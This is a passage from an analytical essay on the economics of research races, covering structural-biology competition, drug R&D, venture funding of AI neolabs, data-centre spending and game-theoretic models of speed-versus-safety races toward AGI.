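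The three groups had 98, 105 and 138 participants. After the first round, and not counting a few people with incomplete data, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose unsafe development significantly more often than the other two. They had also expected attitudes to risk to influence how often people made unsafe choices, but participants' choices among six gambles before the race did not predict their choices during it.

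Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if their rival had just made an unsafe choice.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this was barely statistically significant in one of the two most detailed analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

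A player's position is also hard to separate from their habits in this game, because the only way to get ahead is to make more unsafe choices than the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han turned to these analyses after the data failed to support their original predictions, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect. The pattern fits the theory that followers gamble, but testing that theory would require putting people ahead or behind at random.

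Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. If developers mainly endanger other people, they have less reason to be careful than the participants did.

### When the most promising projects are the most rushed

Outside laboratory experiments, researchers seldom work on problems similar enough to compare. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is one exception. Biologists deposit the shapes they find in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records when each team did its work. It also includes objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail in the experimental data.

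Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Race to the Bottom* to study how competition affects research quality. In their model, scientists who spend longer on a project produce better work but run a greater risk that a rival will publish first. More important projects attract more rivals, so scientists rush them more.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each structure had looked before anyone solved it. They predicted how many citations it would receive from facts that researchers would have known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

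The more promising structures were 4 percentage points more likely to have teams racing for them, a 60% increase from about 7% to about 11%. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom quarter.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why the structures of promising proteins were of lower quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for measures of how hard a protein is to work with, the results barely changed. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose scientists are federally funded to deposit a wide variety of structures for later research. These scientists care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's.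 If difficulty were the cause, the quality of their promising structures should have suffered just as much, but the link between promise and poor quality was weaker for them.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment with scientists from several fields. They described hypothetical projects and randomly varied how promising or competitive each one seemed. The scientists expected more competition for promising projects. When they believed a project was very competitive, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Answers about hypothetical projects are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but here they agree with the records.

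Other teams later improved most of the poor structures, so the lasting damage to knowledge seems small. The main cost is the money spent on those improvements, which nearly always require a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that replicating a typical structure costs $120,000, and that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 repairing work that racing had made worse. When they allow for uncertainty about the cost per structure, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. At $120,000 per structure, replicating 150,000 structures, a little less than the whole database, would cost $18 billion.

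This is unusually direct evidence of waste from a real race, because the structural-genomics groups suggest how scientists would work if being first mattered less. But the cost of repairs covers only one kind of waste. It leaves out any benefit from having important structures two months earlier, and it doesn't show whether too many teams worked on them.

### What the losers lose

How hard people race should depend on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this gap with the same database. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure before publishing it, but the database keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify races in which two teams had each finished the same structure before either knew about the other's result. They found 1,611 between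 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

The losing team was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work, but nearly 20% less likely to publish it in one of the ten leading journals. Its paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's. The loser got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas under winner-take-all it would have got none.

The split also depended on how well known the laboratories were. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it received only 46%, less than the laboratory it had beaten.

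Losing also had some lasting effects. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. The citation gap was 34% for newcomers and 16% for established scientists. Winning one race therefore also puts a scientist in a better position for the next.

Structural biologists believe that the danger is much greater than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them about what might happen after they had submitted a paper:

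| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the last gives a rough measure of a scientist's expected loss. The scientists' estimates imply an average loss of 16% of a paper's citations, while the actual figures imply about 0.6%, so they may be racing to avoid a loss some 25 times smaller than they think. The survey described a particular situation, which could explain some of the gap, but the scientists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with the most similar real cases.

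This is compatible with Camerer and Lovallo's result, even though their participants were too optimistic. Those participants overrated their own skill when deciding whether to enter, while the biologists were already in a race and overrated the threat from rivals. A person can easily make both mistakes. Overconfidence brings too many people into a race, and exaggerated fear then makes them hurry.

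If the team that finishes second still earns 44% of the citations, teams have less reason to rush but more reason to start on a structure that others are already pursuing. The modest penalty for losing therefore does not show that there is little duplication.

The 21% figure also applies only to teams that had already finished. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had done their first experiments when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work than teams that lost after depositing. Many of them added further structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and used the winner's results to help solve their own structures. Their work was then partly new, so the effort was not all wasted. Teams that gave up are harder to count because they may leave no trace in the database.

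Losing a race may have different consequences in other fields. A second paper on a protein's structure is less original than a second paper on an open-ended question, because the protein has only one correct structure. But an independent experiment can confirm the first result, which adds more certainty than a second proof of a theorem would. A company that loses a patent race may get nothing.

### Do drug companies race?

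Economists have produced far more theory than evidence about research races. Hill and Stein name only a few empirical studies, including Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's study of drug companies, *Racing to Invest?* (1994). Drug discovery seems a likely place for races because the companies are large, patents are valuable, and several firms often work on the same disease.

Cockburn and Henderson obtained internal records from ten major drug companies showing how much each spent on individual research programmes. If the companies were racing, one would expect each to respond when its rivals spent more on a disease. But their investments were only weakly related. Each company's spending depended more on its own expertise, the cost of changing its plans, and how scientific opportunities developed.

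They also found that a company's research tended to be more productive when its rivals' research was going well. The likeliest reason is that companies learned from each other's discoveries. A rival's success evidently did more than remove a prize the company had hoped to win.

The study is strong evidence that these companies did not match each other's spending move for move. Lucking and colleagues found that listed companies spend more on research when their product rivals have done more of it, but they looked at a much wider group of firms and a later period.

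However, companies can overinvest without reacting to each other, as in Loury's model, where each firm chooses its spending only once. A weak link between rivals' budgets therefore cannot show that the companies spent the right amount in total. To judge that, Cockburn and Henderson would have needed to know what the last dollar of research added for patients and for other companies, as well as what it earned.

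### When more entrants improve the best result

Prize contests can show what extra competitors contribute. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 programming contests.

They found that extra competitors have two opposite effects. Each programmer has less chance of winning and so makes less effort, but with more people trying, somebody is more likely to find an exceptionally good solution. Extra competitors made the results worse for fairly predictable problems, where the loss of effort mattered more, and better for highly uncertain problems, where the greater chance of an exceptional solution mattered more.

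A hypothetical example shows why the effect of adding entrants depends on how uncertain the problem is. Suppose each entrant's score on a routine problem is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range one point wide. Going from five entrants to ten raises the best score by only 0.08 points on average. On a more uncertain problem, where the range is ten points wide, it raises the best score by 0.76 points. If the extra competition also discourages entrants enough to lower every score by 0.3 points, the best score falls on the routine problem but still rises on the uncertain one.

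So having many entrants can be useful when nobody knows which approach will work, even if most of them fail. This supports the earlier argument that many independent long shots may be worth having. It also suggests that the same number of entrants could be wasteful later in a race, once the right approach is clear.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani measured the quality of the solutions, which matters most to a contest's sponsor. The sponsor pays the winners and gets the losers' work for free. But society also loses the time the losers spent, so a contest can have too many entrants even if each new one improves the best result. In the example, going from five to ten entrants on the uncertain problem raises the best score by 0.46 points after allowing for the lost effort. Whether that is worth five more people's time depends on the value of a point.

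## How well does the AI industry fit the description?

The drug companies that Cockburn and Henderson studied seemed to be racing but mostly did not behave as the models predict. To see how far the models apply to AI, it helps to check separately whether the winner takes nearly everything, whether competitors spend heavily, and whether each has low odds of winning.

### When would a lead last?

A race is winner-take-all only if the winner's lead lasts. A company that builds the best model but loses its customers six months later gets only six months of extra profit.

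In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two national economies that are both developing AGI, one of which starts ahead. Sytsma calls the lead decisive if it keeps widening by itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

A developer's lead in AI shrinks mainly because followers copy ideas and invest to catch up. But being ahead also helps widen the lead, because people use better AI more, and developers learn from that use how to improve it further.

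Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and *z* its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI. (Both are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower, so zero means that the two are level.) If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, Sytsma's model reduces to

yearly change in x = a × x + β × z

yearly change in z = ρ × x + c × z.

Imitation tends to make *a* and *c* negative. The number β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ how much better AI widens its use. If *a* and *c* are both negative, the lead still grows when

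β × ρ > a × c.

Suppose *a* and *c* are both −0.2, so that either advantage on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead shrinks by about 10% a year. If they are both 0.3, it grows by about 10% a year, even though followers imitate at the same rate in both cases.

If *a* is positive, better AI helps its owner improve AI further. The lead then grows even if developers learn nothing from how people use their systems.

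Nobody knows these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. After 20 simulated years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 51% of the runs. In another 28%, the lead was self-widening but still small, with the leader about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 21%, the forces that close the gap were stronger.

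These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The range for *a* was −0.3 to 0.5, so *a* was positive in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78% of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% (82 runs) of the other 1,500 or so. So in this model, extreme dominance depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research and whether the leader can keep the benefit to itself.

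For the top of the range, Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed is unavailable to the follower. At that rate, a twofold lead would become fourfold in less than a year and a half. If only a twentieth were unavailable, this would take more than six years.

A company probably finds it harder than a country to keep a lead. Its researchers can take what they know to a rival, and its customers can switch without moving abroad. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its developers can deploy it reliably. If either assumption fails, the economic prize is smaller.

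### How long have AI leads lasted so far?

Leads in AI have been short so far. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI found the two roughly level on its index of benchmarks, although Anthropic's did much better on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind.

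According to *The AI Neolab Wild West*, by the venture capital firm NEA, developers of open-weight models have reproduced every advance in model architecture from the past three years. NEA concludes that start-ups need some other protection from competitors, such as data that nobody else can assemble.

Anthropic's history also suggests that being early has not been decisive. The company started in 2021, about five years after OpenAI and a decade after DeepMind. The Associated Press reported that its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

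The valuation itself is harder to interpret. Investors might value a company at $1.75 trillion because they expect it to share a large market with several rivals, or because they think it has a 17.5% chance of winning a winner-take-all prize worth $10 trillion. Either way, they think the prize is huge, but the valuation doesn't show how they expect the competitors to divide it.

Past leads may also be a poor guide to future ones. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND notes that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. It adds that rivals can catch up in AI capabilities without catching up economically. A company with more customers and more chips may earn far more from a model that is no better than its rival's. And if AI takes over more of the work of building AI, *a* could turn positive after years of being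 negative. This might not be visible in released models at first, since a company can keep a stronger model for its own research.

People may race even if the prize turns out to be widely shared, because they decide based on what they expect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make this point about countries in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think countries would race because each expected the first to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. The same reasoning applies to companies. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a single winner will take a prize worth $20 trillion, that possibility alone has an expected value of $2 trillion, which is more than all of Anthropic was worth on the stock market.

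### How heavy is the spending?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected data on capital spending by the five US technology companies that build most AI infrastructure. Capital spending pays for long-lived assets, such as data centres and their chips.

| Capital spending, $ billions | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 |
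| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 |

The forecast total for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, while investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter write that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

The comparison with GDP is approximate, because the companies spend some of this money outside the United States. The totals also include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even if all of the $155 billion spent in 2022 was for things other than AI, and that spending hasn't changed, about $600 billion of the 2026 forecast is for AI. The totals also leave out smaller builders. The AI company xAI and four firms that rent out computing power together spent about $38 billion in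 2025.

Heavy spending doesn't prove that companies are racing. Wachter and Wachter explain the increase in spending with a model that has no rivalry. In the model, AI capital suddenly becomes more productive, so companies want more of it. Productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to account for the investment growth projected through 2027.

They reach that figure by assuming that companies invest only as long as they expect the last dollar to pay for itself. In a race, part of that dollar's return would come from business taken from rivals, so companies might spend just as much for a smaller gain in productivity. The spending data fit both explanations, so they cannot show whether total spending is above the efficient level.

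Some of the companies that pay for the data centres also don't need any particular lab to win. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to use. Amazon can earn money from that capacity whichever of the two is ahead, although it would suffer if both needed less than expected. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, a loser gets nothing for its spending.

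Spending could also make a lead last longer. In another version of Sytsma's model, hardware is scarce and the leader uses part of its extra income to buy more of it. Let μ measure how strongly extra income feeds into hardware, and let *h*, a negative number, be the rate at which a hardware lead would otherwise fade. If investment responds quickly, the lead can grow without AI that improves itself, provided that

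β × μ > a × (h + μ).

If *a* and *h* are both −0.2 and β is 0.5, the lead starts to grow only when μ is above about 0.057. Sytsma matches the possible values of μ, from 0.003 to 0.1, to AI infrastructure spending of between 0.3% and 10% of GDP. The threshold is therefore nearly 6% of GDP, well above the 2.4% forecast for 2026. If β were 1, the highest value Sytsma considers, the threshold would drop to about 3.3%, just below the 3.4% that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027. The comparison is very rough, but it suggests that spending on this scale could begin to affect how long a lead lasts, at least if developers learn a great deal from how people use their systems.

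### What are neolabs betting on?

Frontier labs mainly risk losing to one another, whereas neolabs usually don't yet know whether their main idea works.

Flapping Airplanes, which the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith in late 2025, wants to train AI with far less data and computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October. The October round valued it at $6 billion, four times its January valuation, although it had no product on sale.

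GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, was one of the company's first backers. GV's *Better Wings* calls the company an "anti-consensus bet" and praises teams willing to take substantial risk. GV predicts that the next leap in AI will come from a new approach, not a bigger cluster of computers, but doesn't say how likely this company is to find it.

Some of the company's work is less of a gamble. It is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of each chip would be extremely valuable. The company plans to eventually sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies, so it could succeed without overtaking any frontier lab.

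David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher, launched Ineffable Intelligence with the more ambitious goal of using reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first major funding).

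Reinforcement learning has worked well on narrower problems. Silver and three of the company's recent recruits worked on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. But many real tasks lack the clear signal of success that winning a game provides. Kahn's article gives no estimate of the company's chances.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026 to automate research. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that AI agents would propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again. The agents would start with machine learning and later work on problems such as better medicines and cheaper solar energy.

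In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. Dean expects the work to take a long time but doesn't estimate the odds of success. Dean also claims that staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but doesn't say how this was measured. The company didn't disclose its valuation, though Business Insider had reported talks in August at about $10 billion.

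None of these founders or backers gave a probability of success. This is unsurprising, since a low estimate might put off recruits and later investors, and few people could check a high one.

### How many neolabs are there?

The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs that had together raised $94.3 billion since 2024, only 16 of which had disclosed any revenue. The figures come from *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the firm's report that appeared on the news site Sina Tech (新浪科技).

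These figures come from Leonis, a venture investor. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025) describes it as a San Francisco firm with a new $25 million fund. A fund that small cannot buy much of a company worth billions, and the Leonis report finds that neolabs with cheaper research are the best fit for venture capital.

Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives a different total, of more than 40 companies and $40 billion. Radical is not neutral either, since it co-led Discovery Loop's funding round. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions, because Leonis includes companies working on humanoid robots and drug discovery, as well as Mistral, a French developer that already has annual revenue of about $400 million.

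Both totals are small compared with the spending on data centres. Even the Leonis figure, which covers more than two and a half years, is only about an eighth of what the five large companies expect to spend in 2026. It is still a lot of money for venture capital. The law firm Cravath (2026) puts all US venture investment in 2025 at a little over $339 billion, driven mainly by AI.

### What odds do the investors need?

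Investors rarely publish their estimates, but the price they pay shows the odds they need to break even. Leonis compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is worth $32 billion when the investor buys in and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. The other is worth $1 billion and needs another $300 million. The last row of the table follows from the returns if we assume that failure leaves the investor with nothing and ignore how long the investor waits.

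| | Expensive lab | Cheap lab |
|---|---|---|
| Value when the investor buys in | $32 billion | $1 billion |
| Further money needed | $15 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Investor's return if the lab reaches $100 billion | 2.5 times | 87 times |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 40% | 1.1% |

The first price exists in the AI industry. Kotite and Rosenberg report in *The Rise of NeoLabs* that Safe Superintelligence, a lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reached a valuation of $32 billion within about a year and a half without publishing a roadmap.

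An investor who pays that much for a long shot must think the lab could be worth more than $100 billion. If it could become worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic did, the return would be about 44 times the investment, and the investor would need odds of only about 2.3% to break even. A high valuation can therefore reflect good odds, an enormous prize, or just investors' excitement.

Leonis thinks excitement explains a good deal. Thinking Machines, a neolab that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, had raised money at a valuation of $12 billion and reportedly sought a new round at $50 billion in late 2025. Little had become public about its research in the meantime that could explain a fourfold increase. The round did not go through.

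### What is left if the research fails?

The break-even odds above assume that a failed lab is worth nothing, but a failed lab may still have researchers whom other companies badly want. Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead the training of a model close to the frontier. It cites the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character as labs that kept some value after they could no longer continue on their own. In 2024, Microsoft hired founders and staff from Inflection, Amazon from Adept, and Google from Character.

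Recovering part of the investment lowers the odds an investor needs. If success returns *m* times the money and failure returns a fraction *f* of it, the investor breaks even when the chance of success is

(1 − f) / (m − f).

If investors could recover half their money after a failure, the odds of success they need would fall from 40% to 25% for the expensive lab and from 1.1% to about 0.6% for the cheap one. But they may not recover that much, because a large company may pay well for a team when only one is for sale, but much less if twenty labs fail in the same year.

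Researchers are also partly protected if the bet fails, because they draw a salary while they work and can usually return to a large company afterwards. Leonis reports that a neolab hiring a senior researcher from OpenAI or DeepMind may have to compete with a retention offer worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. A high valuation helps the neolab compete by making the shares it offers look valuable. Radical Ventures writes that neolabs give researchers much of the freedom of a start-up together with the stability of a well-funded organisation, although frontier labs and large technology companies still pay more.

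Suppose a researcher earns $5 million a year at a frontier lab and could join a neolab for three years at $2 million a year, with shares that will be worth $300 million if the research works. The researcher would give up $9 million in pay, so the move breaks even if the research has a 3% chance of working. Without a salary at the neolab, the break-even chance would be 5%. If failure also meant two years without work, it would rise to about 8%.

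Founders can reduce their risk further if investors let them sell some of their shares early. A founder who owned 10% of a $6 billion company and sold a tenth of that stake would receive $60 million and keep it even if the research failed.

Investors can also limit their losses by paying in stages. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of success. If investors pay it all upfront, success has to be worth at least $20 billion for them to break even on average. Now suppose they can first spend $100 million on a test that one project in five passes, and projects that fail it have no chance of working. They spend the other $900 million only if the project passes, so the average cost falls to $280 million and success has to be worth only $5.6 billion.

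Biotechnology investors do something like this, because each phase of a clinical trial gives them a result they can compare with those of other drugs. Leonis points out that neolabs have no equivalent. Investors instead look at who has joined the company, how much computing power it has secured and how it performs on its own private tests. If investors can learn little from these signs about whether the idea works, stopping early saves little money. Some investors also commit a lot from the start. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million before it raised a billion, but Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop each raised more than $1 billion in their first round.

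Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to disappoint. In one dataset that Rothschild & Co describe, roughly three quarters lost money. A fund that divides its money equally among 20 labs and loses everything on 19 will still break even if the last returns 20 times what the fund paid. But all 20 may fail, as with the hundred independent bets described earlier. Spreading the money doesn't make an overpriced lab worth buying. It also helps less if the labs all depend on continued enthusiasm for AI, since they could run out of money together.

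Some backers have stakes in competing approaches. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, invested in Discovery Loop and backed Flapping Airplanes through GV. Yann LeCun, whose neolab AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, also invested in Discovery Loop. The chip maker Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 companies on the Leonis list. It can also earn something from a lab that fails, if the lab spent money on Nvidia's chips.

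These cushions make people more willing to accept long odds, and they can draw more teams into a race. In the earlier example, 496 teams paid 2 each to compete for a prize of 1,000. If every losing team could recover half its cost, 998 would enter, each with about half the chance of winning. The effect on society depends on where the recovered money comes from. If another company hires the losing team and uses its knowledge well, society loses less from the failure, but a company that overpays for the team only takes over part of the loss.

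### Which companies fit the description?

Frontier labs fit the spending condition best. The companies that build their data centres record much of the spending in their own accounts, but the labs have committed to use a good part of the capacity. Each lab's odds of winning may be well below one half, since several are close together. But even a one-in-four chance with a product that already sells is very different from the bets in the earlier examples, which failed 99 times out of 100.

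Neolabs fit the low-odds condition better. Their backers describe them as bets against the prevailing approach, and few have disclosed any revenue. Nobody has published a success rate for them, and most are too young to have one. Some have raised a lot of money without having a product, although together neolabs spend far less than the large technology companies.

It is uncertain whether the winner-take-all condition holds for either frontier labs or neolabs. No frontier lab has yet turned a lead into lasting dominance, though that could change if AI greatly speeds up the leader's research. A neolab may not need to win the main prize, because it can sell a useful improvement to other companies or sell itself to a larger one.

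## What do models of the AI race calculate?

Economists have built several models to calculate how much of the effort in an AI race is excessive. AI companies' spending and valuations aren't enough to calculate this, so economists specify what the competitors want and compare what they do with what would be best if they acted together. Some models measure the excess in money, and others in speed or danger.

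### Too much investment

The most direct estimate of overinvestment comes from *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In it, the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul models companies that choose how much capital to commit, and when, as they compete for a few dominant positions in the AI market. The market is winner-take-most, so the winners get a large share of the revenue from AI.

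The companies in the model invest about 1.5 times the efficient level under what Rungcharoenkitkul considers conservative assumptions, so about a third of their investment is excess. They invest about three times the efficient level, with about two thirds of it excess, when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more AI when it gets cheaper. If those ratios applied to the roughly $600 billion that the five largest builders may spend on AI in 2026, the excess would be about $200 billion in the first case and $400 billion in the second.

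The cause is similar to the entry externality. Part of the revenue that a company expects from new data centres would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

A much simpler contest than Rungcharoenkitkul's shows the effect. Suppose four companies divide AI revenue in proportion to what each invests, and total revenue is 20 times the square root of total investment. Together they would earn the most by investing 100, which brings in 200 and leaves a profit of 100. But each company can increase its own profit by investing more than 25, so they keep raising their investment until the total reaches 306. Revenue is then 350, and their joint profit is 44.

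How much new revenue the extra capacity brings in depends on how strongly customers respond to price. In the example, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. If it raised them by 5%, the rivals would invest 2.4 times the amount that maximises their joint profit, instead of 3.1 times. When customers respond less to price, more of an expanding company's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

However, the example compares investment with the level that is best for the companies, while Rungcharoenkitkul compares it with the socially efficient level. These levels can differ greatly because customers gain from cheap AI. If the example also counted customers' gains, the best total investment would be 400, and the rivals' 306 would be too little. So any estimate of overinvestment depends on how it values the benefits to customers and on whether anyone can use the losing companies' equipment.

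Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's parameters to match company accounts and disclosed deals. These show how much companies invest and borrow, but not whether the market is winner-take-most, which the model assumes. Wachter and Wachter explained the same investment boom without rivalry, by assuming that AI capital had become more productive. The figure of 1.5 is therefore best read as how much companies overinvest if they are in a winner-take-most contest.

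### What debt adds

Excess investment does more harm when companies have borrowed to pay for it. Suppose a company's equipment cost 100 and would sell for only 60 in a bust. If the company borrowed 30, it can repay its lenders and may be able to wait for the market to recover. If it borrowed 80, it may have to sell at once, and its lenders would then lose 20.

AI hardware is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which may be short of money at the same time as the seller. Forced sales then push prices down further, which economists call a fire sale. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from fire sales grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts. Companies also commit money early to gain a head start, before they know how much customers will pay, which makes a bust more likely.

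Some of the money returns to the company that invested it, as when a supplier buys shares in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its sales to that customer. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that trouble at one company could spread to others through these links, especially where the network of financial ties is more concentrated.

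In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), published in January, BIS economists judged the risks to financial stability moderate but expected AI companies to rely increasingly on debt instead of their own cash. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank also used contest theory in its annual report and found that the industry's total payoff minus its investment falls as competition drives spending up. According to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul compares the boom with the American canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom.

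### Trading safety for speed

The companies in the BIS model would overinvest even if AI were perfectly safe. Most other models of the AI race are about danger.

Many models of the AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In that paper's model, teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much of its capability to give up for safety. If a team has capability *x* and chooses safety *s*, its performance is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest performance wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

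Suppose each team thinks that losing is as bad as a disaster. A team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still just beat a rival that chooses zero, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the two teams are level, both choose zero because any higher level would let the other team win, and disaster is certain.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, among bitter enough rivals, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead is enough to win. If luck also affects who wins, public information about capabilities often makes the race safer. Teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they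 are close.

In the original model, only the winner's system could cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the losers' systems cause one too. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions. Each team also has a reason to spend less on safety and rely on the others to be careful.

### Why race towards a bad outcome?

The 2016 model treats each team's capability as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, which they call doom.

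When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The quotation comes from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

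An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 150, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, a firm's expected payoff is

- 0 if nobody builds AGI
- −25 if it builds AGI itself
- −75 if a rival builds AGI.

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that expects a rival to build it is better off by 50 if it builds AGI first.

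With these payoffs, building AGI has a positive expected value as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 40%. Suppose more firms means less safety, so that the chance is 20% with two firms, 35% with four and 45% with six. The critical size, where the expected value falls to zero, is then between four and six firms. Firms keep racing beyond it because AGI would still be built if one of them quit.

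In the model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the cutoff. With few competitors, firms may use the extra resources to make AGI safer as well as faster, so limiting computing power could increase the risk. This result depends on firms being free to move resources between speed and safety, and on safety work reducing the risk.

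A firm may also gain by credibly committing to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in the model respond by slowing down too. This could explain why executives who are racing also ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

### When a shared danger fails to deter

Danger discourages a competitor from racing only if the competitor can avoid the danger by holding back. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), isolates this condition in a game between two countries. Each country chooses normal development or accelerated development, which gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI.

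The first country to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared risks of hasty development.

If both develop normally, a country that switches to acceleration raises its expected payoff from the race by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

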